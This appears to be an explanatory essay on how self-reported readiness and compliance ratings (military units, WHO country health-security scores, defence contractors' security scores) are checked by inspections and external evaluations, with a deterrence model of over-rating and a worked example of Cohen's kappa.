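It is weaker still as evidence about C-levels. The 297 days of mandatory training don't enter the C-level calculation, because the training level depends only on a unit's essential tasks. Officers also said they took more care with reports that mattered. One officer would be accurate if a battalion or division commander was going to see the figures, but looser if they were "going into a staff" and wouldn't affect an important decision. A readiness rating should therefore get more care. But the captain who reported 90 per cent of his vehicles as ready thought that number didn't matter, and vehicle condition is part of the C-level. Officers decided for themselves which reports were unimportant, and they disagreed. Some thought it acceptable not to report a gun going off by accident, which others considered a serious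 breach of discipline.

The complaint is much older than this study. In 1970 another War College study called inaccurate reporting "rampant throughout the Army", based on evidence from officers ranking from lieutenant to brigadier general. According to *Army's paradox*, a commentary shared on RallyPoint, a website for service members, some readers after 2015 agreed with Wong and Gerras, while others felt the two had unfairly attacked the officer corps. These reactions are opinions about the study, not replications of it.

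GAO's site visits offer some independent support on one narrow point, that units sometimes have to report events before they happen. Such reports can be wrong even if everyone involved is honest. A colonel told Wong and Gerras that his brigade's weekly report was due on Friday, so battalions reported on Thursday and companies on Wednesday, and the companies had to describe events that hadn't happened yet. GAO's auditors had found much the same thing in the readiness reports, where one official finished January's report in mid-December.

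### Should commanders be able to overrule the numbers?

The argument for letting commanders adjust a rating is that they know things the data leave out. Suppose a battalion measures C-2 and has every captain's post filled, but most of the captains arrived last month and the commander has just watched them get lost on an exercise. The commander ought to be able to report C-3. Another battalion might measure C-3 because many of its mechanics lack a formal qualification, although they have kept its vehicles running all year. C-2 may describe that unit more fairly. The lowest-area rule makes cases like this second one fairly likely.

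Fixed rules are meant to let a superior compare units without the ratings being skewed by their commanders' temperaments. They also give a commander a reason to refuse when a superior asks for a better number. Until 2010, Army and Marine commanders rated their units for assigned missions by giving a "percent effective" figure with no supporting data. When both services began to require personnel and equipment figures as well, GAO judged that the ratings had become more objective, which seems right because commanders could interpret "80 percent effective" very differently.

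But commanders would still exercise judgement if upgrades were banned. In the earlier example, one untrained task held a unit at T-3. If the commander decides that the unit only "needs practice" at that task, its training level rises to at least T-2, and its overall tier may rise too. It is better for commanders to use their judgement in an open upgrade, such as from C-3 to C-2, because others can then see the measured level beside the reported one, which they can't do when the judgement is hidden in a generous training grade.

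An organisation should probably allow upgrades, require a written reason for each one, and show users both the measured and the reported tier. It should also count the upgrades. The lowest-area rule is harsh and gives commanders more to correct upwards, so more upgrades than downgrades would not prove that they are inflating their ratings. But if a commander upgrades every month for the same reason, the organisation should find out whether the scale is measuring the wrong thing or the commander is making excuses.

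### When over-rating pays

A small model helps to show when a self-interested rater would exaggerate. Let *G* be what the rater gains by reporting a tier that is too high, and *L* what the rater loses if caught. Let *q* be the chance that somebody checks the rating, and *d* the chance that a check detects the exaggeration. The expected loss is then *q* × *d* × *L*, and over-rating pays when

*G* > *q* × *d* × *L*

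Suppose *G* is 10, *L* is 50 and *d* is 0.8. The expected loss is *q* × 0.8 × 50, or 40*q*, which equals the gain when *q* is 0.25. Checks therefore deter exaggeration only if they cover more than one rating in four. If they cover one in ten, a rater who exaggerates gains 10 and expects to lose 4, for an expected net gain of 6.

The quality of the check matters as much as the number of checks:

| Chance that a check detects the exaggeration | Share of ratings to check before over-rating stops paying |
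|---|---|
| 0.8 | More than 25 per cent |
| 0.4 | More than 50 per cent |
| 0.2 | Even checking all of them only breaks even |
| 0.1 | No amount of checking is enough |

The last rows look a lot like the reviews that GAO described. If a headquarters looks at every report, *q* is 1, but if its staff see only the figures that the unit sent, they are unlikely to notice when those figures are wrong. Small exaggerations near a cut-off are especially hard to catch. An inspector who finds 78 per cent of vehicles working a week after the unit reported 80 can't easily say that the report was false. A no-notice inspection raises *d*, because the unit has no time to prepare. The software warnings detect contradictions reliably, but they fail because the commander can ignore them without penalty, so *L* is close to zero.

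An organisation can also reduce *G*. Part of the gain from over-rating is that the commander avoids whatever happens to people who report bad news. If honest commanders lose promotions, their superiors have raised *G*, and the organisation will need more inspections to offset the increase. An earlier edition of the Army's regulation, excerpted by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, tried to address this by stating that the report was "not a unit report card" and that nobody should use it to compare commanders. The rule is sensible but hard to follow, because a superior who has seen two battalions' ratings can hardly forget them when recommending one of the commanders for promotion.

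The model also works for under-rating if *G* is the extra money or people that a low rating brings. It assumes that a rater who is caught is penalised but keeps the gain. If the rater loses the gain too, the required rate of checking in the example falls from 25 per cent to about 21.

A deterrence model leaves out honest error. A commander who misreads the rules gains nothing by it, so a bigger penalty won't help, though training might. Checks are still useful because they find such mistakes, even if they deter nobody. Optimism is harder to deal with. A commander who has spent a year training a battalion may sincerely believe that it is better than it is, and won't be deterred by an inspection they expect to pass.

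In the model, lying also has no downside for an officer unless somebody catches it. Most officers do mind lying, so the right-hand side of the inequality should include another term, *H*, for that discomfort. Wong and Gerras argue in effect that the Army has been reducing *H*. An officer who has signed for dozens of trivial things that never happened feels less discomfort at the next signature, including one on a report that matters. They recommend using samples or audits to verify minor requirements, and relying on the officer's word only for important ones.

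Finally, some raters are judged on the progress of those they rate, as military advisers may be when they grade the forces they train. Such a rater gains from a low first rating as well as a high final one, so both need checking.

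## Checking a rating independently

The headquarters reviews that GAO criticised were weak mainly because the reviewers saw only what the units had sent them. Inspecting the unit in person is a stronger check, and it is stronger still if the inspectors keep the date secret, test the unit against an opponent, or have outsiders produce their own score on the same scale. These checks take money and time, so most organisations can use the best ones for only some of the things they rate.

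### Reviewing records

A records review compares a rating with the paperwork behind it. The US Department of Defense uses one to check companies that hold sensitive but unclassified military information. Government staff read a company's security plan, which describes how it meets each requirement, and look for descriptions that don't properly address the requirement. The department expected its programme offices to do most of these reviews during visits they were making for other reasons, which keeps the cost low.

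A review like this can cover every unit or company. GAO's database searches, for example, covered thousands of readiness reports. It is also good at finding gaps and contradictions, but a reviewer can't tell whether a plan's claims are true just by reading it. If a company writes that its computers lock after ten idle minutes, the reviewer can judge whether ten minutes is short enough, but not whether the computers actually lock.

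Comparing records that different people made can help a reviewer check a rating. A battalion that claims 400 trained drivers should have about 400 entries at the office that issues the licences. The reviewer first needs to find out whether the battalion supplied both numbers, because the comparison is worthless if it did.

### Announced inspections

The US Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey examines ships and reports to Congress each year on their material condition. Its inspectors learn far more than they would from reading records. In June 2022, for example, the board assessed the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* at sea, where sailors demonstrated a firefighting hose on the flight deck.

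Ziezulewicz (2023), in *Fleet's material condition keeps getting worse, new INSURV report says*, reports that the board found a slight decline in the fleet's condition in fiscal year 2022, resuming a slow fall that began in fiscal 2017. This is some evidence that the board grades honestly, since a board that mainly wanted to please the Navy would be unlikely to keep reporting a decline.

It is weaker evidence about the size of the decline, because the board had changed its formula to follow the Navy's maintenance manual more closely and had dropped the scores for administrative programmes and for demonstrations of major systems. The board considered the new figure a more focused measure of material condition, and it probably is. But a planner who wants to know what a ship can do would still need the demonstration scores.

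The obvious weakness of an announced inspection is that the crew can prepare for it. Under a policy from fiscal 2020, a ship is overdue if it goes more than three years without an inspection, so even a captain who isn't given a date could guess roughly when the inspectors would come. Some preparation has lasting value, since a pump that the crew repairs for the inspection still works afterward. But borrowed spare parts have to be returned, and the score then overstates the ship's usual condition.

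The board also warned Congress that it was short of staff. An inspection body with too few people must either inspect fewer ships or inspect each one less thoroughly. Outsiders can detect a drop in the number of inspections by counting them, but they can hardly tell when inspections become less thorough.

### No-notice inspections

In early 2026 the US Air Force announced that it was bringing back no-notice inspections of combat readiness. According to Task & Purpose's *Air Force to bring back ‘no-notice’ combat readiness inspections* (2026), Lieutenant General Scott Pleus, the acting vice chief of staff, said that a large team of inspectors would arrive unannounced, but he gave few other details and didn't say how often. A few weeks earlier the Air Force had cut its scheduled standards and readiness reviews from four a year to one, after feedback from airmen.

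Surprise inspections deter exaggeration much better than scheduled ones. Suppose a unit rates itself every month and is inspected once a year. If it knows which month the inspection will come, it can exaggerate in the other eleven with little risk. If the inspection is equally likely to come in any month, every rating has a 1 in 12 chance of being checked.

In the deterrence model described earlier, with an 80 per cent chance that a check detects the exaggeration, the expected loss is 1/12 × 0.8, or one-fifteenth of the penalty. Exaggeration therefore pays unless the penalty is more than 15 times the gain. One surprise a year is much better than one appointment, but it won't deter many people if the penalties are mild. (This is a little pessimistic, because an inspector who finds half the mechanics missing will doubt last month's report too.)

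Pleus seems to want a large penalty. Military Times quotes him as saying, "If they fail an inspection, that is the commander's fault." But commanders don't control everything inspectors look at, and one could fail because the Air Force never bought the parts for their aircraft. The fleet's mission-capable rate was only 62 per cent in fiscal 2024, and Pleus himself said the service had to buy more parts.

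Punishing a commander for an accurate low rating would encourage others to hide their shortages. It would be better to punish commanders for ratings that inspectors find to be false.

Surprise also limits what inspectors can test. They can order a unit to pack up and get its aircraft ready to leave, which is roughly what the Air Force's inspectors did in 2025. A two-week mock battle is hard to stage without notice, because someone has to reserve the airspace and bring in the other units. An unexpected visit also disrupts whatever the unit had planned, which may have been useful training.

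### Exercises against an opponent

It is hard to judge whether a unit can fight until it tries something difficult, even though inspectors can count its aircraft and watch people load them. In March 2026 the 163d Attack Wing in California had a nine-day inspection that included a 24-hour power and network outage, jammed radios and an outbreak of flu-like symptoms. DVIDS's *163d Attack Wing completes Combat Readiness Inspection, exercise Grizzly Talon* (2026) describes airmen working in full protective gear during a record heatwave while more than 200 of them ate from a field kitchen.

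These problems came from a script. An opposing force, a group that plays the enemy and tries to win, can look for weaknesses the scriptwriter didn't think of. Exercise Ready Tiger, in April 2026, came closer to this. The 23d Wing had to run operations from several sites and launch jets while responding to simulated enemy attacks, some of which targeted public opinion instead of the airfields.

The wing was also largely grading itself. Its own inspector general staff wrote the objectives and evaluated the performance, according to DVIDS's *IG assesses 23d Wing combat readiness during Ready Tiger* (2026). Observers from other commands and a Marine squadron helped to assess the exercise, which must have made a serious failure harder to overlook, but the wing had still set the objectives.

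Results like these are hard to turn into a tier. The fighters in Ready Tiger came from a base in Florida and the communications team from Washington state, so a good result would show that this combination of units could work together that week, but not that the 23d Wing has everything it needs. Results also depend on the opponent, so a unit that wins may be no better than one that loses to a bolder, cleverer enemy.

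Exercises are therefore better for finding a unit's weaknesses than for ranking it against others, unless every unit faces the same opponent under similar conditions. They also use fuel, flying hours and several days of everyone's time. Both these accounts come from the military's own media service, so the praise in them is weak evidence of how well the wings did.

### When the checker loses its staff

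The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of weapons, not units, to establish whether a new weapon works before troops have to rely on it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that some of the office's functions were redundant, weren't required by law, and affected how quickly the Pentagon could deploy the best systems.

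The order left room for 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader in an office that had employed 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, traces what happened next. Authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. (Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) put the cut at nearly 100 civilian posts, which can't be right for an office of that size.)

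The recovery was uneven. The cyber assessment programme fell from 10 posts to 5, then rose to 9, while the group that covers land warfare fell from 19 to 4 and had only 5 in January.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell 35 per cent, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Several factors contributed to that drop, so it can't all be attributed to the staff cuts.

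Oversight is especially limited for weapons that the Pentagon is buying through a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, even though it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them.

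GAO worried that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". The damage is easy to miss because a weapon that nobody examined has no bad findings, just like a weapon that passed. If the office reports fewer problems, readers will need to know how many programmes it examined, and how closely, before treating this as good news.

### Countries that score their own health defences

When outsiders score the same thing on the same scale, anyone can measure the gap between their score and the self-assessment. Probably the best public example is preparedness for health emergencies. The International Health Regulations require 196 states to report each year to the World Health Organization (WHO) on their ability to detect and handle outbreaks and other emergencies. Each government's own officials decide its scores.

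Doubts about these reports grew during the West African Ebola epidemic. In 2015 WHO teams visited countries that the disease might reach. In the Eastern Mediterranean region, 84 per cent of the countries they assessed had reported emergency plans for points of entry such as airports, but the teams found plans in only 30 per cent. All the countries had reported a committee to coordinate parts of government, but the teams found such a committee in only 25 per cent.

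Bell, Tappero and colleagues (2017), who give these figures in *Joint External Evaluation*, point out that the visitors used an Ebola checklist, which had a different purpose from the annual report. A government with a general plan for its airports might honestly have met the annual report's standard and failed the checklist. Still, wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

WHO approved a new check, the Joint External Evaluation, in 2016. A country has to request one, and it scores itself first. Eight to twelve international experts read those scores, visit for about a week and discuss 19 subjects with the country's officials. The two sides then develop the final scores jointly. These scores aren't quite independent, because the experts have seen the country's own scores and must negotiate with the people who wrote them. Both factors probably narrow the gap between the country's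 scores and the final ones.

Early comparisons found a large gap between countries' self-reported and external scores. *Measuring Global Health Security* (Tsai and Katz, 2018) compared the external scores of 32 countries with their annual self-reports from the same year. The external scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower on a five-point scale, or 20 to 30 points out of 100. *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations* (Tsai and Turbat, 2020) later reported the same gap for 74 countries, probably including most of the original 32.

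The gap between self-reports and external evaluations shrank in 2018, when WHO rewrote the self-report form. *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour, 2019) found an average gap of 18 points in 2017 and 0.5 in 2018. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest comparison, matched 108 external evaluations of 93 states with self-reports from the same year. Self-scores averaged 13.2 points higher over the whole period (95 per cent confidence interval 10.3 to 16.0).

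| Comparison | Period | External evaluations | Self-score minus external score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and Katz | Early evaluations | 32 | 20 to 30 |
| Tsai and Turbat | 2016–2017 self-scores | 74 | 20 to 30 |
| Kandel and colleagues | 2017 | Not stated | 18 |
| Kandel and colleagues | 2018 | Not stated | 0.5 |
| Bishowkarma and colleagues | 2016–2017 | 52 | 20 |
| Bishowkarma and colleagues | 2018–2020 | 31 | 8 |
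| Bishowkarma and colleagues | 2022–2023 | 22 | 6 |

(Bishowkarma and colleagues also had three evaluations from 2021 and early 2022, when the pandemic had nearly stopped them.)

Between 2017 and 2018, the average self-score in Kandel and colleagues' data fell from 75 to 53, while the average external score fell only from 56 to 53. Governments may have become more honest, but the form had also improved. The old form had 256 questions. The new one had 24 indicators, each with five specifically described levels for a country to choose from. If the old questions had made it easy to claim too much, one would expect self-scores to fall in this way, though the countries in the two years may also have differed.

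The remaining gap also has a partly innocent explanation. Razavi, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*, matched the items on the 2018 form with those in the external evaluation. Of 24 self-report items, 13 matched directly and 10 matched closely, but the close ones tended to ask for less detail, so a country could score well on them without exaggerating. For example, a single self-report item on communicating with the public during an emergency corresponded to five external ones.

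An average gap near zero can also hide a lot of disagreement. In the 2018 data, self-scores were 6 points higher than external scores for preparedness and 5 points lower for animal diseases that spread to people. In *Lack of Alignment Between WHO Joint External Evaluation and State Party Self-Assessment*, Stone, Weg and colleagues (2022) tried three ways of matching the two scales, using data from 2018 and 2019, and concluded that the scores still didn't align.

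The good results from 2022 and 2023 also warrant some caution. Bishowkarma and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for 25 of 28 indicators, but with only 22 evaluations, a moderate difference could easily go undetected. Self-reports still scored 6 points higher overall.

They also found that countries' own scores and outsiders' scores agreed best among low-scoring and high-scoring countries, and they take the agreement at the low end as confirmation that those countries really need help. It is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they sorted countries by the average of the two scores. A country that gives itself 90 and gets 30 from outsiders averages 60 and ends up in the middle group, as do nearly all countries whose two scores differ widely. A donor who has only the self-report would want to know how often a country that gives itself 30 also gets about 30 from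 outsiders, and sorting by the average doesn't show that.

### Why the gap differs between countries

Tsai and Turbat tested whether governments exaggerate when nobody at home can contradict them. They expected smaller gaps in countries with strong civil liberties, where journalists and the public can examine official claims. In the raw figures, however, freer countries were more common in the large-gap group. Once Tsai and Turbat accounted for human development, a combined measure of income, education and life expectancy, civil liberties made no clear difference. Higher development was associated with about three times the odds of a larger-than-average gap.

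They suggest that highly developed countries interpret the standards differently. Another reason is arithmetical, since outsiders can lower a country's score by a large amount only if the country claimed a high one.

The newer data don't show the same pattern. Bishowkarma and colleagues found an average gap of 11.0 points in high-income countries and 11.5 in low-income ones. Most of the high-income evaluations dated from 2016 and 2017, when gaps were largest, which should have raised that group's average. Income isn't the same as development, and the groups had only 19 and 24 evaluations, but I'd be wary of any claim that rich countries over-rate themselves more.

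The self-scores also fell between 2016 and 2017, before the new form existed. Tsai and Turbat suggest, among other explanations, that countries may have learned the standard from the external evaluations, or may have lowered their claims because they expected experts to visit. If the second explanation is right, the checks improved ratings that nobody had yet checked, as a deterrence model would predict. The scores alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

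There is no gold standard for this kind of preparedness, as Bishowkarma and colleagues acknowledge, and the external score depends on which experts visit, so it should not be treated as the truth. A visiting team may ask for evidence that a laboratory network works, while the officials who filled in the form thought it was enough that the network existed. WHO could learn more from the same visits if the experts recorded their own scores before seeing the country's.

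### Contractors that score their own security

US defence contractors that handle controlled unclassified information must follow SP 800-171, a set of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company that meets them all scores 110. Each company sends its score to a government database. A company with a lower score also gives the date by which it expects to reach 110, under a contract clause reproduced by the Defense Acquisition Regulations System (2022).

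The government can check the score with a medium or a high assessment. A medium assessment is the records review described earlier. In a high assessment, government staff also watch the company's staff at work to confirm that the security works, according to a briefing for contractors by DIBCAC (2020), the Pentagon's centre for these assessments. The self-assessment and both government assessments use the same scoring rules, so their results are easy to compare. The rules generally give no credit for partly meeting a requirement. A company that has trained nine-tenths of its staff may be tempted to count the training requirement as met, although it would get no credit under the rules. Some over-rating is probably due to this kind of generosity rather than fraud.

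DTC Today reports that MORSE Corp scored itself at 104 and that an outside audit put it at −142. Scores can fall below zero because companies lose points for each unmet requirement, and some requirements are worth more than one point. To fall from the maximum of 110 to −142, MORSE must have lost 252 points on at most 110 requirements. It paid $4.6 million in a 2025 settlement, of which $851,000 went to a whistleblower inside the company. Penn State University settled for $1.25 million in 2024 over claims about inflated scores, in a case involving its former chief information officer.

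Cases that end in settlements suggest that insiders can find problems a document review would miss, since they already know which parts of the plan are false. These cases don't show how accurate the typical contractor's self-rating is. An organisation that protects and rewards people who report false ratings gets a check that runs all year.

Figures for contractors in general are of poor quality. HCRS, a company that sells compliance help, repeats another company's claim that audits found errors at 75 per cent of contractors that had attested to meeting every requirement. An error could mean a score that was one point too high or 200 points too high. HCRS also benefits if contractors are worried, so the figure is at best a reason to look for better data.

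Surveys differ on whether contractors trust their own CMMC scores. In Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*, 96 per cent of contractors were confident that their score would survive scrutiny, while Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* describes contractors whose scores are rising but who doubt their accuracy. Kiteworks sells security software, so it too has a stake in the subject.

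The Pentagon responded to weak self-scores by requiring companies to get certified under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The first phase relies on self-assessment, and the second was to require many contractors to pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm. DCMA, the agency that manages defence contracts, says its own assessment centre is the only body authorised to assess those outside firms. The centre also has sole responsibility for the highest level of certification.

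In a study covered by MeriTalk, 63 per cent of contractors that had had an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt. Of them, 97 per cent had used an adviser or a managed service to prepare. These companies were assessed early and had help, so the pass rate for others may well be lower.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon announced a 60-day review of the programme and kept only the first phase in place. Kiteworks says this suspends the outside assessments but leaves the contractors' other duties in force, including self-assessment and liability for false claims. Sixty days from the announcement was 11 September. Unless the Pentagon restores the second phase, most scores will continue to depend on self-assessment by the companies seeking the contracts.

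### Four questions about independence

Users can judge the value of an independent check by asking who chooses the checker, who pays, what the checker may see, and who decides what is published. The answers differ considerably among the systems described here.

| Question | Joint External Evaluation | Exercise Ready Tiger | Pentagon assessment of a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | WHO, after the country asks for a visit | The wing used its own inspectors, and other commands sent observers | The Pentagon |
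| Who pays? | Governments, foundations and other donors | The military | The Pentagon |
| What may the checker see? | The country's self-score, discussions and field visits over about a week | The exercise | Documents at the medium level, working systems at the high level |
| Who decides what is published? | WHO shares the report with the country before posting it | The report goes to commanders and higher headquarters | The Pentagon posts the score after the contractor has had a chance to dispute it |

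A country can't pick its evaluators from the pool of experts, and according to *Governing and Measuring Health Security*, they can't be its nationals. But it can decide whether and when to be evaluated. Only two of the 108 evaluations in Bishowkarma and colleagues' data were in the Americas, so the average gap is very weak evidence about that region. In commercial certification, the company usually hires its own assessor and can look for a lenient one. Government checks on assessors reduce this risk, provided the government revokes the accreditation of those who pass everybody.

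A checker can be influenced through its whole budget, not just the fee for a visit. Hegseth could weaken the Pentagon's test office by cutting its staff, without overruling any of its findings. GAO asked whether the office's existing authority over its own staffing was enough for the oversight that Congress expects. A checker is safer if the people whose work it examines don't set its budget, although even a legislature may want to save money or protect a favourite programme.

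Access can be a problem even when nobody is hiding anything. GAO asked whether the test office needed more secure workspace to oversee classified programmes, and whether the Pentagon should build its own store of test data instead of relying on one that a contractor manages. Inspectors should choose which vehicles, files or people they examine, since a unit that chooses for them will naturally offer its best.

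The rated body should be able to correct mistakes before a rating is published. The Department of Defense (2021) lets contractors rebut a government score before it goes into the database, which seems fair. But a rated body can also use this right to delay or bury a bad result. By July 2017, 52 countries had completed a Joint External Evaluation and WHO had posted 27 reports, with the others still in preparation. If the countries with the worst scores took longest to agree on the text, anyone who averaged the published scores would have overestimated how prepared the world was. Publishing each report on a fixed date, with the country's objections printed beside the score, would prevent this.

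## Calculating how far two sets of ratings agree

Suppose 100 units rate themselves on a three-tier scale, with tier 1 the best, and outsiders then rate them on the same scale. The figures are invented, but in most of the disagreements the units gave themselves a better tier than the outsiders did, which is also what happened when outsiders checked countries' health scores.

| Self-rating | Outsiders: tier 1 | Outsiders: tier 2 | Outsiders: tier 3 | Total |
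|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18 | 16 | 4 | 38 |
| Tier 2 | 2 | 24 | 14 | 40 |
| Tier 3 | 0 | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Total | 20 | 44 | 36 | 100 |

In the totals, 38 units claimed tier 1, while outsiders put only 20 units there. Two sets of totals can match even if the raters disagree about every unit, so it is better to start from the nine cells inside the table.

### Agreement and direction

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of units that got the same tier from both raters. Those units lie on the diagonal:

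exact agreement = (18 + 24 + 18) ÷ 100 = 60 per cent

This figure is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the other 40 units misrated themselves. Four of them claimed tier 1 when outsiders put them in tier 3, which is a much more dangerous mistake than being off by one tier.

The cells above the diagonal hold the units that rated themselves higher than outsiders did, and the cells below it hold those that rated themselves lower:

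over-rated = 16 + 4 + 14 = 34

under-rated = 2 + 0 + 4 = 6

A large number of agreements can hide a pattern in the disagreements, so it helps to look at the disagreements separately. UCSF's *Reliability and measurement error*, a teaching chapter on medical tests, gives the example of mothers and clinicians who judged whether 282 girls had reached an early stage of puberty. Clinicians said yes for 44 per cent of the girls and mothers for 37 per cent, but in 28 of the 37 disagreements the clinician said yes and the mother said no.

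The split of 34 to 6 is even more lopsided. If errors were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur less than one time in 100,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the units may not have overrated themselves, since outsiders who were too strict would produce the same split.

Mean over-rating combines direction and size. Thirty units were one tier too high, four were two tiers too high and six were one tier too low:

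mean over-rating = (30 × 1 + 4 × 2 − 6 × 1) ÷ 100 = 0.32 of a tier

This helps compare one year with the next, but like any average of tiers, it assumes that the steps between tiers are equal. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out, as they partly did in the 2018 health scores.

### Kappa

Some agreement would occur even if the ratings had nothing to do with the units. Imagine that a clerk shuffled the outsiders' 100 ratings and dealt them out at random. A unit that claimed tier 1 would have a 20 per cent chance of being dealt a tier 1, so about 38 × 0.20 = 7.6 units would agree on that tier. Adding the other two tiers gives the expected agreement:

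expected agreement = (38 × 20 + 40 × 44 + 22 × 36) ÷ 100² = 0.331

Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the raters got from that baseline towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

= (0.60 − 0.331) ÷ (1 − 0.331) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than with the shuffled ratings. The kappa for the 100 units is 0.4, so agreement is 40 per cent of the way from the shuffled level to perfect.

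According to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical review of agreement measures, Cohen's first example had two psychologists sorting people into schizophrenic, neurotic and brain-damaged. Because those categories have no order, it made sense to count every disagreement equally. Cohen (1968) later allowed partial credit in *Weighted kappa*, which suits tiers because they are ordered. With linear weights on a three-tier scale, an exact match gets full credit, a one-tier difference gets half, and a two-tier difference gets none.

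In the example, 60 units match and 36 are one tier apart, so the weighted agreement is 0.60 + 0.36 ÷ 2 = 0.78. If the ratings were shuffled, on average 33.1 units would match and 48.8 would be one tier apart, so the expected weighted agreement is 0.331 + 0.488 ÷ 2 = 0.575.

weighted kappa = (0.78 − 0.575) ÷ (1 − 0.575) = 0.48

Weighted kappa is higher because most of the disagreements are small, but it also depends on the weights. Quadratic weights, another common choice, give three-quarters credit for a one-tier difference and raise the result to 0.57. UCSF points out that researchers can report a higher kappa by choosing different weights, without any improvement in agreement. An organisation should therefore choose its weights before it sees the ratings.

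Neither version of kappa depends on the direction of the errors. If the self-ratings and outside ratings changed places, 34 units would be under-rated and 6 over-rated, but kappa would still be 0.40. An organisation that fears over-rating more than under-rating needs to publish both counts alongside kappa.

### What can mislead in a kappa

Kappa also depends on how many units are in each tier. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two examiners who judged whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88 per cent, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. When the researchers altered the data so that about half the eyes passed and the examiners still agreed on 53, kappa rose to 0.77.

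The same thing could happen when an army improves. If almost every unit reaches tier 1, the shuffled ratings will also agree most of the time, and kappa may fall even though the raters are no worse at their job. Comparing kappas between years or countries is therefore risky unless units are spread across the tiers in similar proportions.

Systematic over-rating can raise kappa slightly. *Agreement between self-reported and general practitioner-reported chronic conditions among multimorbid patients* notes that differences between the two raters' totals lower the agreement expected by chance. If the raters still agreed on 60 units but the outsiders' totals matched the units' own (38, 40 and 22), there would be no net over-rating, and kappa would be 0.38 instead of 0.40.

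Over-rating limits how high kappa can be. Because 38 units rated themselves tier 1 and outsiders gave that rating to only 20, at least 18 ratings must differ. With these totals, the raters can agree on at most 82 units, so the highest possible kappa is 0.73.

Kappa is also an estimate if the 100 units are a random sample from a larger force. McHugh's formula, from an introduction to kappa in Biochemia Medica, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.55. Published bands for interpreting kappa label the lower end "fair" and the upper end "moderate", while McHugh considers anything below 0.60 inadequate. Kowalska and colleagues call such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and they are surely right, since nothing in the formula makes 0.60 special. McHugh's advice to report exact agreement alongside kappa is more useful than the cut-offs.

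A better benchmark is how well outsiders agree with each other. UCSF describes a study of seriously ill children in which one observer stood at the bedside and another watched by video. Their kappas were 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the symptom. Two observers at the bedside agreed no better, so the video was unlikely to explain the disagreement. If two outside teams visited the same military units and reached a kappa of only 0.45, the units' 0.40 would be reasonably good by comparison.

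*The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005) says that non-independent ratings can also affect kappa. Kappa would probably be too high for the health evaluations, because the experts see the self-scores before giving their own.

### Checking only the top tier

A superior who needs capable units will care most about the top row. Outsiders confirmed 18 of the 38 units that claimed tier 1, so a superior who picks one of these units at random has a 47 per cent chance of getting one whose rating was confirmed.

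Agreement is higher when calculated from the outsiders' ratings. Outsiders put 20 units in tier 1, and 18 of those had claimed it, so a superior who considers only units with a tier 1 self-rating would still include 90 per cent of the best ones. However, 20 of the other 80 units, or 25 per cent, had also claimed tier 1.

The 47 per cent confirmation rate depends heavily on how many good units there are. If 50 of the 100 units deserved tier 1, and units were exactly as truthful as before, 90 per cent of the 50 good units and 25 per cent of the other 50 would claim it, making 45 + 12.5 = 57.5 claims. Outsiders would confirm 78 per cent of those claims. A rise in the confirmation rate therefore doesn't prove that commanders have become more honest.

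Suppose the outsiders can make only 38 visits, and they make all of them to the units that claimed tier 1, the top tier. The number of tier 1 units falls from 38 to 18. These visits could lower the count or leave it unchanged, but could not raise it, because none of the units visited could move up. The 2 units that the outsiders would have raised from tier 2 stay there, so the final count is 18 instead of 20.

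Doctors call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a set level, so they know little about how many men below that level have cancer. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that leaving out the unchecked cases makes a test look better at detecting a condition and worse at recognizing when it is absent.

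The 38 units are an extreme case of this, because all of them had claimed tier 1. Outsiders confirmed 18 and rejected 20. Judged on these units alone, self-rating appears to identify 100 per cent of the best units, instead of 90 per cent, and never to exclude a weaker one, although it excluded 60 of the 80 weaker units.

To correct for this, outsiders could also visit a random sample of the other 62 units, but a small sample gives a poor estimate of a rare error. If they visit 15 of the 62, they have about a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 2 under-rated units. Scaling up what they find gives an estimate of 0, about 4 or about 8 under-rated units, depending on whether they find none, one or both, and never the correct 2. The full title of the prostate paper describes this difficulty, adding that the corrections fail "when there are few false negatives".

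### When the outsiders are wrong too

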